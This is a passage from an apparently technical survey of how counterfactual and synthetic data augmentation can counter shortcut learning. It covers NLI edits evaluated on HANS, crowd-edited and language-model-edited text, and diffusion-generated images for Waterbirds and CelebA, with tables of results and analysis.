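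| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | The committee praised the architect. | The architect was praised by the committee. | Entailment |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | The committee praised the architect. | The committee was praised by the architect. | Non-entailment |

Inversion with a transformed hypothesis lets a program flip the label by rule. Every sentence entails itself, so two copies of a sentence form an entailment pair. Swapping the subject and object in the second copy changes the label and keeps all the words, apart from an occasional change such as "contains" to "contain". The result is nearly always a minority example, with high overlap and no entailment. The other edits contradict the shortcut less directly because they leave less overlap. The word "praised" does not occur in the original premise above, and passives add "was" and "by".

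The largest set had 1,215 pairs, the most that inversion with an original premise could produce, and was only about 0.3% the size of MNLI. The researchers also drew random samples of 405 and 101 pairs. As a control, they shuffled the words of both sentences in some pairs and gave each pair a random label, to test whether scrambled text alone could teach BERT that word order matters.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had shown that fine-tuning BERT repeatedly on the same data can give very different HANS scores. Min and colleagues used 100 runs from that experiment as their baseline. They trained BERT five times on each augmented dataset, and fifteen times on each size of dataset made with the most successful edit.

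Writing the pairs by rule guarantees that they break the shortcut, but asking a language model for more data of the same kind does not. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on MNLI and had it write new pairs with each label. Of the new pairs with complete word overlap, 92% were entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI.

### What the new examples changed

The table gives BERT's accuracy on the overlap pairs in HANS where the right answer is non-entailment. Without augmentation it was 0.28, below the 0.50 that guessing would give.

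| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Passivisation, transformed hypothesis | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Passivisation, original premise | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Both edits, transformed hypothesis | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Shuffled words | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Inversion with a transformed hypothesis was the most effective edit, probably because it contradicts the shortcut most directly. Most of the gain came from the first 405 pairs. Shuffling the words gave no significant improvement, so changing the word order isn't enough unless the label depends on it. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 0.84 throughout.

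These results came from imperfect data. Some pairs were wrongly labeled "non-entailment". For example, "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer. Other sentences made no sense, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage". BERT could have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever a hypothesis was absurd, but this would not have helped on HANS, where the swapped sentences are plausible.

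BERT's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on overlap pairs where the right answer is entailment, but its average across both labels rose from 0.62 to 0.75. If BERT had just started answering "non-entailment" more often regardless of the sentence, its gains on one label and losses on the other would have cancelled out. It therefore gained more than the coreference system, which lost its gender shortcut on the hardest WinoBias sentences but was no more accurate on average.

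The results for separate constructions give a better test of the two hypotheses. These are the scores before and after adding 1,215 inverted pairs, none of which Min and colleagues had chosen to illustrate anything but a swapped subject and object:

| Construction in HANS | Non-entailment, before → after | Entailment, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subject-object swap | 0.19 → 1.00 | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 0.41 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
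| Relative clause | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
| Conjunction | 0.45 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
| Passive | 0.01 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.67 |

The perfect score on swaps could be due to inoculation, since the added pairs have the same structure. The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are harder to explain that way. After augmentation, given the premise that the judge behind the manager saw the doctors, BERT usually no longer concluded that the doctors saw the manager. The missed connection hypothesis predicted these gains, since it holds that a few examples of one kind can lead BERT to use grammar it already has.

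Scores on non-entailing passives were low, peaking at 0.29 with 405 added pairs and falling to 0.13 with 1,215. Adding passivised pairs instead gave a score of only 0.01. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a strong enough representation of the passive. If so, representational inadequacy would explain the low scores.

But the drop on entailing passives suggests another possible cause. Every inverted pair swaps the two nouns and is labeled non-entailment. A model that learned "nouns in reverse order mean non-entailment" would get both kinds of passive wrong. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", even though the nouns are swapped. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", even though the nouns are in the same order.

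Such a rule can't account for all the results. "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", and BERT improved greatly on pairs like this, where the nouns stay in order. It may have learned some real grammar along with a crude rule about noun order. BERT also did very well on HANS after training on all thirty templates, which included passives, so its failure on passives doesn't prove that it can't represent them. It may only have needed examples of them.

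Accuracy on non-entailing pairs stayed low for the other two heuristics, rising from 0.05 to 0.23 for subsequences and from 0.13 to 0.18 for constituents. As a result, the overall HANS score increased only from 0.57 to 0.62. Some methods that change the training procedure do better.

A small experiment on a newer model also suggests that a model can have useful syntactic knowledge without using it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that pass information between words) that help a model link a phrase to a distant gap in the sentence, as in "the book that she read". In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9% without any new training examples. The gain is slight, and the score remains close to chance.

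### HANS scores of newer models

Fine-tuning on MNLI still produces the shortcut in models that are much larger than BERT and pretrained on far more text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both models reached 92–93% on MNLI and at least 99% on the entailing pairs in HANS, but on the non-entailing pairs Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%. BERT did worse in *UNMASK* (2026), scoring 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on non-entailing overlap pairs.

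Rewriting training sentences without changing their labels has had mixed results. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026), two small models trained on MNLI to imitate larger ones scored about 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. Adding paraphrases raised one model's HANS score to 61% but the other's only to 53%. A paraphrase can reduce the word overlap between a premise and a sentence it entails, but it seldom produces the missing examples, where overlap is high and the premise doesn't entail the sentence.

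Large models can also do the task from instructions alone, without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly classified all the non-entailing overlap pairs they tested, but only 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%, respectively.

A few examples in the prompt can raise or lower a model's accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues included three MNLI examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailing overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while GPT-4's barely changed. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with a few. Their examples apparently came from HANS itself, which may explain the difference. They found almost no HANS text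 in the training data of two similar models, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often whether or not that was correct.

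## Do label-flipping edits by people and language models improve generalisation?

A program can reliably flip the label of an inference pair by swapping a subject and an object, but no comparable rule turns a negative film review into a positive one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore paid people to make such edits, and later projects have used language models.

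### Editing by hand

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a text with its label and rewrote it so that a different label applied. The new text had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Avoiding unnecessary changes breaks the link between a shortcut and the label. If most reviews of horror films in the data are negative, a worker who makes one of them positive should keep the word "horror", so that it occurs with one label in the original and the other in the rewrite.

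For sentiment analysis, the workers revised 2,440 IMDb film reviews, 1,707 of them for training. One edit changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. Two workers revised each review, and they often changed different words. On average, only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both. A single revision therefore shows only some of the ways a review can express an opinion.

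The inference pairs came from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI whose premises describe everyday scenes. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, which gave four new pairs. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker produced a contradiction by moving the students in the hypothesis to a soccer field. Three other workers checked each pair's label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

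### Tests on original and revised text

The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and revised reviews. The SVM here is a linear classifier whose only input is which words occur in a review.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
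| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. Training on both kinds restored most of the lost accuracy, and words such as "horror" and "romantic" lost their weight in the classifier. BERT lost much less accuracy on revised reviews even when trained only on originals, perhaps because its pretraining text contains many more uses of such words.

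A model could score well on revised reviews partly by learning the habits of the people who revised them. BERT could tell original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits leave detectable traces. Text from other sources is a better test. Training on both original and revised reviews, rather than on 3,414 originals, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

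The size of these gains depends on the test set. A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. On these, BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, gained 4.3 points on Amazon, compared with 15.7 in the original experiment.

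The inference results are less favourable. These are BERT's accuracies on SNLI test pairs and their revised versions:

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,330 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,330 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| About 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Edits helped most on revised premises, where they counteract a well-known shortcut. Crowd workers tend to use different words in contradictions than in entailments, so a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,330 original pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. After training on the mixed set, it scored 44.0%. Premise revisions pair the same hypothesis with every label, so the hypothesis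 alone reveals much less. On revised hypotheses, however, training on half a million ordinary pairs worked better than training on the edits.

### Adding noise to the edited words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues explain why edits might help with a linear model. In a simple case of it, a hidden cause z, such as a film's genre, affects both the core feature x₁ and the shortcut x₂, while the label y depends only on x₁:

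x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

Here z and the u terms are independent and have variance 1. Linear regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0, so the correlation alone does no harm. But suppose that the regression sees x₁ only with random measurement error of variance s. The weights become

w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s), w₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

With s = 1, the core feature has a weight of 0.6 and the shortcut 0.2. As the error grows, w₁ tends to zero and w₂ to one half. A label-flipping edit sets x₁ without regard to z, so the shortcut gets zero weight, as in Joshi and He's model, even when x₁ is noisy. The researchers argue that learning an imperfect representation from limited data has a similar effect to measurement error, although a neural network does not measure words with error.

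If the edited words are the core features, replacing them with random words in the training data should hurt accuracy, especially on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm on such text, or even help. The table shows how replacing either all the edited words or all the unedited words in the original training reviews changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Words replaced | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
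|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Edited | about −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| Unedited | about −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results for the edited words fit the prediction well. Words selected automatically as important, using a network's attention or gradients, did not show the same pattern, so the human editors seem to have identified something that the automatic methods did not.

The evidence that the unedited words mainly contain shortcuts is weaker. Removing them slightly helped the SVM on Yelp but clearly hurt BERT. A similar experiment on inference used words that people had highlighted as relevant to the label. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% without the highlighted words and to 70.8% without the others. The task had only two labels, so 53.3% is close to guessing. But the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers had chosen pairs with at least ten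 highlighted words, and many of these pairs had few other words to replace.

### Comparisons with the same amount of ordinary data

Adding edited examples also enlarges the training set, which could account for some of the benefit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using the inference data that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,330 original and revised pairs, on five random samples of 8,330 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,666 originals alone. Each round of training had 20 runs with randomly chosen settings.

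On MNLI, whose sentences come from different kinds of text, training on the edited data worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results on most of the challenge tests were similar. The edited data gave worse results than even the 1,666 originals on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The addition doesn't change the meaning, but its negation may lead a model to predict a contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this shortcut. There is some support for this in the edits, since "no" was one of the ten words that workers most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

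Edited copies also repeat most of the original text. The augmented set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. New examples expose a model to more of the language, although edits may give it more information about the features they change.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, found a similar trade-off in question answering. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed a few words of a question to reverse its answer, and kept trying until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped those on which these workers disagreed, leaving 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

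The researchers first held the training set at 3,700 questions and varied the share of edits. One set contained only independent originals, while another contained about 950 originals and their edits. The share of edits made no clear difference on two of the three tests. When the researchers instead kept 1,000 originals, accuracy rose steadily as they added up to three edits of each.

Edits therefore did better than new questions when the same budget bought more of them. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new question, a budget for 1,500 new questions pays for roughly 2,140 questions in groups of one original and three edits. Models trained on the larger set were 9% more robust to small changes in a question and 4.5% more accurate on questions from another dataset. This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that an edited question improves a model more than a new one does.

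The sentiment results are more encouraging because edited data still did better than an equal amount of original data. Joshi and He attribute such mixed results to edits that change only some of the core features.

### Edits by smaller language models

Early attempts to automate label-flipping edits did poorly. In their follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text in a different tone, to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews after training on the original film reviews and the systems' output. Training on human edits gave 83.3%, and training on the same number of original reviews gave 80.0%. The systems did better on tweets, where training on the output of two of the four beat training on original reviews by over six points.

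In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) divided the work between a model and people. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on pairs of similar sentences. A user can specify a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and use blanks to mark where it should go. Given "It is great for kids", the model might generate "It is not great for kids" or replace "great" with "scary". An automatic filter removes sentences to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

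Crowd workers must label Polyjuice's output because it has no information about a task's labels, and 40% to 63% of its edits kept the original label, depending on the task. Training on 4,000 ordinary sentiment examples plus 2,000 edits, rather than on 6,000 ordinary examples, raised accuracy on two sets of tweets from 88.9% to 90.7% and from 84.8% to 86.4%. Accuracy on film reviews stayed about the same.

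In a pilot on inference, random edits seemed no more useful than extra ordinary pairs. The researchers therefore put the blanks at words that might matter, such as prepositions, so that an edit could move a surfboard from "beneath" its owner to "next to" him. Training on 1,574 of these edits and 20,000 ordinary pairs did not improve accuracy on MNLI, but it raised scores on three of four challenge tests by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Human edits produced similar gains.

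CrossAug obtains its labels from the way it constructs the examples. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, designed it for fact verification, where a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, claims with phrases such as "did not" are usually false, so a model can often ignore the evidence. CrossAug starts from a true claim and uses a language model, BART, to write a false version. It then finds the words that changed and makes the same substitution in the evidence. A claim about how long a film took to shoot gives these four pairs:

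| | Evidence: over 30 days | Evidence: less than 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: over 30 days | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: less than 10 days | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim now occurs once with each label, so a model can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. Nobody checks the new labels, but the program leaves the evidence unchanged if more than three words of the claim changed, because longer substitutions often produce nonsense. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.9% on a version of FEVER without the wording shortcut, and fell from 86.2% to 85.3% on FEVER itself. On the version without the shortcut, adding only the false claims raised accuracy to 61.0%, while adding only the changed evidence raised it to 67.1%. Seeing the same claim with two different pieces of evidence evidently helped more.

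The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes CLEVER, a later method that adds no new examples. It trains a second model on the claims alone and subtracts that model's output from the main model's. On claims without the shortcut, CLEVER was at least 5.85 points more accurate than CrossAug.

### New examples with a filter against shortcuts

A generator can write complete examples instead of edits, but it may then copy the shortcuts in its training data. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. The label was often wrong, so they added a training penalty for giving a hypothesis a high probability under the wrong label. They then removed pairs whose label was assigned a low probability by a separate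 inference model.

A second filter looks for shortcuts. The researchers listed simple features that should not reveal the label, including single words, sentence length and word overlap. For a feature that occurs in n examples, a share p of which have a given label, they calculate

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

The score is zero when the label makes up one third of these examples, as expected if the three labels were equally likely. If a word occurs in 900 examples and 400 are contradictions, z is about 7.1. With 4 contradictions out of 9, the share is the same but z is only 0.7, because chance could easily produce that share in so few examples. The filter rejects a new example if it contains one of the highest-scoring features for its label, and updates the scores as the dataset grows.

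This filter would have removed about 85% of the SNLI-style output, because GPT-2 had learned the shortcuts well. The researchers therefore also trained the generator to avoid them. When they filtered both the original MNLI and the new pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.7% on HANS but fell from 83.9% to 82.6% on MNLI. When they left the original data intact, its accuracy was 62.6% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. Part of the larger gain on HANS therefore came from removing real majority examples, not from adding synthetic minority ones.

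The label check may throw away correctly labelled minority examples, because the model that makes it learned from the original dataset and may have the least confidence in those examples.

### Edits by large language models

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to edit SNLI premises. A parser splits each premise into phrases, and a program replaces one phrase at a time with a blank. GPT-3 then fills the blank so that a chosen new label should apply. Simple rules remove edits that copy the prompt or rely on obvious tricks such as negation. Finally, a strong inference model, DeBERTa, estimates the probability of the new label before and after each edit, and the method keeps the edits that raise it sharply.

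Crowd workers labelled 510 of the selected GPT-3 edits without seeing the originals. They agreed with the intended label for 83.1%, compared with 82.6% for the human edits in the earlier SNLI data. Many of the disagreements involved the unclear boundary between neutral and contradictory pairs. The label had changed, though not always to the intended one, in 93.3% of the GPT-3 edits and 88.2% of the human ones.

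The researchers added about 65,000 original and edited pairs to 100,000 SNLI pairs and trained a large version of RoBERTa on them. The average score on seven robustness tests rose from 71.0% to 77.5%. That average gives larger tests more weight, and one test supplies over 60% of the examples. With each test weighted equally, the score rose from 74.8% to 79.9%. Training on all 549,000 SNLI pairs gave an equal-weight average of only 75.9%, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding the 8,330 pairs of the hand-edited dataset instead gave 77.8%, over half the improvement with about an eighth of the added data. DISCO's advantage therefore seems to come partly from scale. Some of it may come from DeBERTa, whose predictions determine which examples the smaller model is trained on.

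Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) report in *iFlip* that language models newer than GPT-3 still often fail to change the label in a single attempt. Their method lets the model revise its edit several times. After each attempt, the model receives a classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction, and feedback in ordinary language. They found that training on the resulting examples substantially improved accuracy and robustness.

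Recent evaluations, however, mostly measure the label flip rate rather than label accuracy. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes the flip rate as the main measure of whether an edit works, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the share of edits that change a model's prediction. This measure suits edits meant to explain the model, but edits used as training data need to change the correct label. If a classifier treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, adding a harmless "not" may flip its prediction and leave the true label unchanged. The edit would count as a success, but training on it with the flipped label would strengthen the shortcut. A high flip rate is therefore little guide to how many labels are wrong.

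Minimality has a similar problem. Evaluations usually measure it by how much of the original text survives, but a short edit can still change the wrong words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also checks whether a model's changes fall on words that people have marked as evidence for the label. The smallest edits are also not always the most useful for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed larger changes, which produced more natural and varied reviews and worked better than human edits in some sentiment experiments.

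## Can image generators supply the missing groups?

Moving a bird from water to land means changing most of the picture, while changing a pronoun in a text takes only one word. Researchers usually test methods for making such image edits on Waterbirds, which has 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, and on CelebA, where blond men are the only rare group.

| Training images in CelebA | Women | Men |
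|---|---:|---:|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

A classifier that answers "not blond" for every man is correct for 98% of the men in this training set. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

An image generator can add images of a rare group by editing real images so that only the shortcut attribute changes. It can also generate new images from a description of the group, such as "waterbird on land".

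### Moving birds to new backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026) edit real images in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They trained a network to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images with labelled patches. A second network fills the hole each bird leaves. During training, a program randomly resizes, shifts and rotates each bird and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The method needs no background labels. It takes half the backgrounds from landbird images and half from waterbird images, which gives roughly equal amounts of land and water because bird type and background are so strongly correlated.

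The researchers trained classifiers on all four groups and then on the two majority groups alone. One of their baselines was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent:

| Method | All groups | Majority groups only |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
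| Background swapping | over 92 | 92.2 |

Group DRO cannot give minority examples more weight when the training set has none. Background swapping can still build the missing groups from majority images, so its accuracy hardly changes.

Waterbirds is a favourable test for this method because the dataset was also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The quality of the filling mattered little, and even scrambled pixels worked well. But cutting and pasting can't change an attribute such as gender, which is part of the face.

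Other editors use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. They generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, usually guided by a text prompt, and they can also repaint part of an existing picture. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) repaints the background. It criticises earlier methods, including one called DDB, for changing the object and keeping the old background, which may still contain misleading cues. This objection is only partly convincing, because a label-flipping edit pairs the same background with both labels. A background cue would still predict the label mainly if some images had no edited copy.

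### Generating images of a named group

Some earlier projects trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on the biased dataset. A GAN pairs a generator with a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images. Most recent projects instead start with a diffusion model already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures.

Such a model may have learned the same shortcut as the classifier. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, asked Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, for waterbirds on land. More than half of the sample images they show contain water, even though the prompt explicitly excluded it. They compared this plain version of the model with three ways of fine-tuning it on the training images:

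- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) trains a small number of additional weights for each group.
- **DreamBooth** links a special token in the prompt to a small set of images. Its designers meant it for a single subject, such as one particular dog.
- **Clustered DreamBooth** divides each group into clusters of similar images and trains a separate model on each cluster, because blond men, for example, have little in common except their hair and gender.

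Each method produced 5,000 images per group. CLIP, a model that measures how well images and text match, scored each image on its resemblance to the class name and to the real images in its group. The researchers kept the top-scoring 75%, trained a classifier on them, and then retrained its last layer on the real training set.

They also repeated the experiment on versions of the datasets that were 99.9% majority examples. Because these had almost no real images of the rare groups, they fine-tuned the generators on common groups and changed the prompt, for instance using a model trained on blond women to generate blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

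| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

Group DRO, which adds no images, did better than every generator on the original datasets. Its accuracy fell sharply on the extreme versions, while the two DreamBooth methods lost less than seven points. Generators are therefore most useful when there are almost no real minority examples.

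The synthetic images seem to account for most of this success. The classifier trained on Clustered DreamBooth images scored 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA before its classification layer was trained on any real images. The generators had learned from real images, however, so the classifier still benefited from those images indirectly.

The method was less reliable on UTKFace, a set of face photographs in which the label is gender and the shortcut is age. In the 99.9% version, Clustered DreamBooth reached 60.5%, compared with 67.8% for plain Stable Diffusion. Clustered DreamBooth's pictures of girls included some boys, some greyscale images and some that looked nothing like the dataset. CLIP had not filtered these out, and there were too few real pictures of girls to compare them with.

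### Finding rare groups without labels

Basu and colleagues needed to know the group of every training image. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, try to find the rare groups automatically, on the assumption that images with the same shortcut attribute tend to look alike. Their method has six steps:

1. CLIP converts each training image into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors within each class.
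2. Each cluster gets its own token, and the researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "a photo of landbird" followed by the cluster's token.
3. A program merges clusters whose tokens have become very similar. Otherwise, several near-identical clusters would each count as rare.
4. The generator produces as many new images as there are real ones, choosing each merged cluster with a probability inversely proportional to its size. A cluster of 25 images is ten times as likely to be chosen as one of 250.
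5. A classifier trains on the real and synthetic images together, using ERM.
6. The generator makes a second, much smaller set with the same number of images from each merged cluster. The researchers use this set for last-layer retraining.

To check the first step, Luo and colleagues measured purity, the share of images that have the most common shortcut attribute in their cluster. It was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA. Treating each class as one large cluster would already give 86.0% on Waterbirds, so the gain there is modest. On CelebA it would give only 58.0%, so the clusters there do separate men from women.

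SAGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM. The best of the other methods without group labels scored 88.7% and 78.0%. DDB scored 93.0% and 85.8%, but used more information about the groups. SAGE's improvement over ERM would be much smaller if measured against the ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned them using group labels in the validation set.

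Most of SAGE's improvement comes from the sixth step. Without it, adding thousands of synthetic images to the main training set raised worst-group accuracy only to 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA. Adding the same number of images from plain Stable Diffusion, without targeting rare clusters, slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, to 70.5% and 44.1%. Training on real images alone and then retraining the classification layer with a few hundred synthetic ones raised it much more, to as high as 88.6% and 82.6%.

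These best scores depend on the size of the small set. On Waterbirds, 312 images gave 84.1%, 468 gave 88.6% and 624 gave 85.9%. Someone without group labels would have no direct way to tell which size was best.

### When traces of synthesis become a shortcut

Synthetic images may help so little in the main training set because a classifier can learn to recognise them. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) explains why this matters. Suppose a generator adds enough images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water to the Waterbirds dataset that the two kinds of bird are equally common on each background.

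| Group | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 3,442 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 873 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0 |

The background alone now predicts the correct label only half the time. But every synthetic image breaks the old shortcut, so a classifier that can detect traces of the generator can follow the background in real images and predict the opposite in synthetic ones. This rule is right for 8,870 of the 9,110 images, or 97.4%. In use, where all the images are real, it makes the same predictions as the old shortcut.

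Adding synthetic images to the majority groups as well does not fully solve the problem. Let Y be the label, B the shortcut attribute and G the source of an image, real or synthetic. Qraitem and colleagues prove that if different labels favour different values of B in the real data, then every dataset made by adding synthetic images has

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

This is because adding generated images leaves the real ones unchanged, so B still predicts Y among them. The theorem does not show that a network will use this pattern. Whether it does depends on how easily it can tell real images from generated ones, and diffusion models leave detectable fingerprints in their images.

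From Fake to Real (FFR) trains a classifier first on synthetic images divided equally among the groups, then on real images alone. Each stage uses only synthetic or only real images, so the classifier can't use traces of synthesis to predict the label. The researchers tested FFR on SpuCo Animals, which has two kinds of bird and two sizes of dog, each with a misleading background. They averaged the results over versions in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background.

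| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Real only | 30.6 |
| Synthetic only | 51.2 |
| Real plus a balanced synthetic set, mixed | 48.9 |
| Real plus synthetic images to equalise the groups, mixed | 59.5 |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6 |
| Synthetic, then real (FFR) | 72.6 |

Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the classifiers give some direct evidence of the problem. In a few synthetic pictures of dogs, the classifiers trained on mixed data relied on generator errors such as a paw with three toes, while the FFR classifier relied on other features of the dog.

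Only part of FFR's advantage comes from balancing the synthetic images. In a test on smiling and gender in face photographs, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% with balanced ones. Synthetic images with the same imbalance as the real data gave 69.6%, so nearly half the gain came from the additional pretraining.

The second stage can also undo the first, because the real data still contain the shortcut. When Basu and colleagues ran FFR on the 99.9% version of CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 22.8%. Their own method freezes the representation in the second stage to prevent this. On the original CelebA, it scored 84.1%, compared with 48.3% when they mixed the same kind of synthetic images with the real ones. Traces of synthesis may not explain the whole difference, since real images can influence every layer in mixed training but only the last layer in the two-stage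 method.

Background swapping avoids the problem in another way. All its training images are composites, so signs of cutting and pasting occur with both labels.

### Correcting a biased generator

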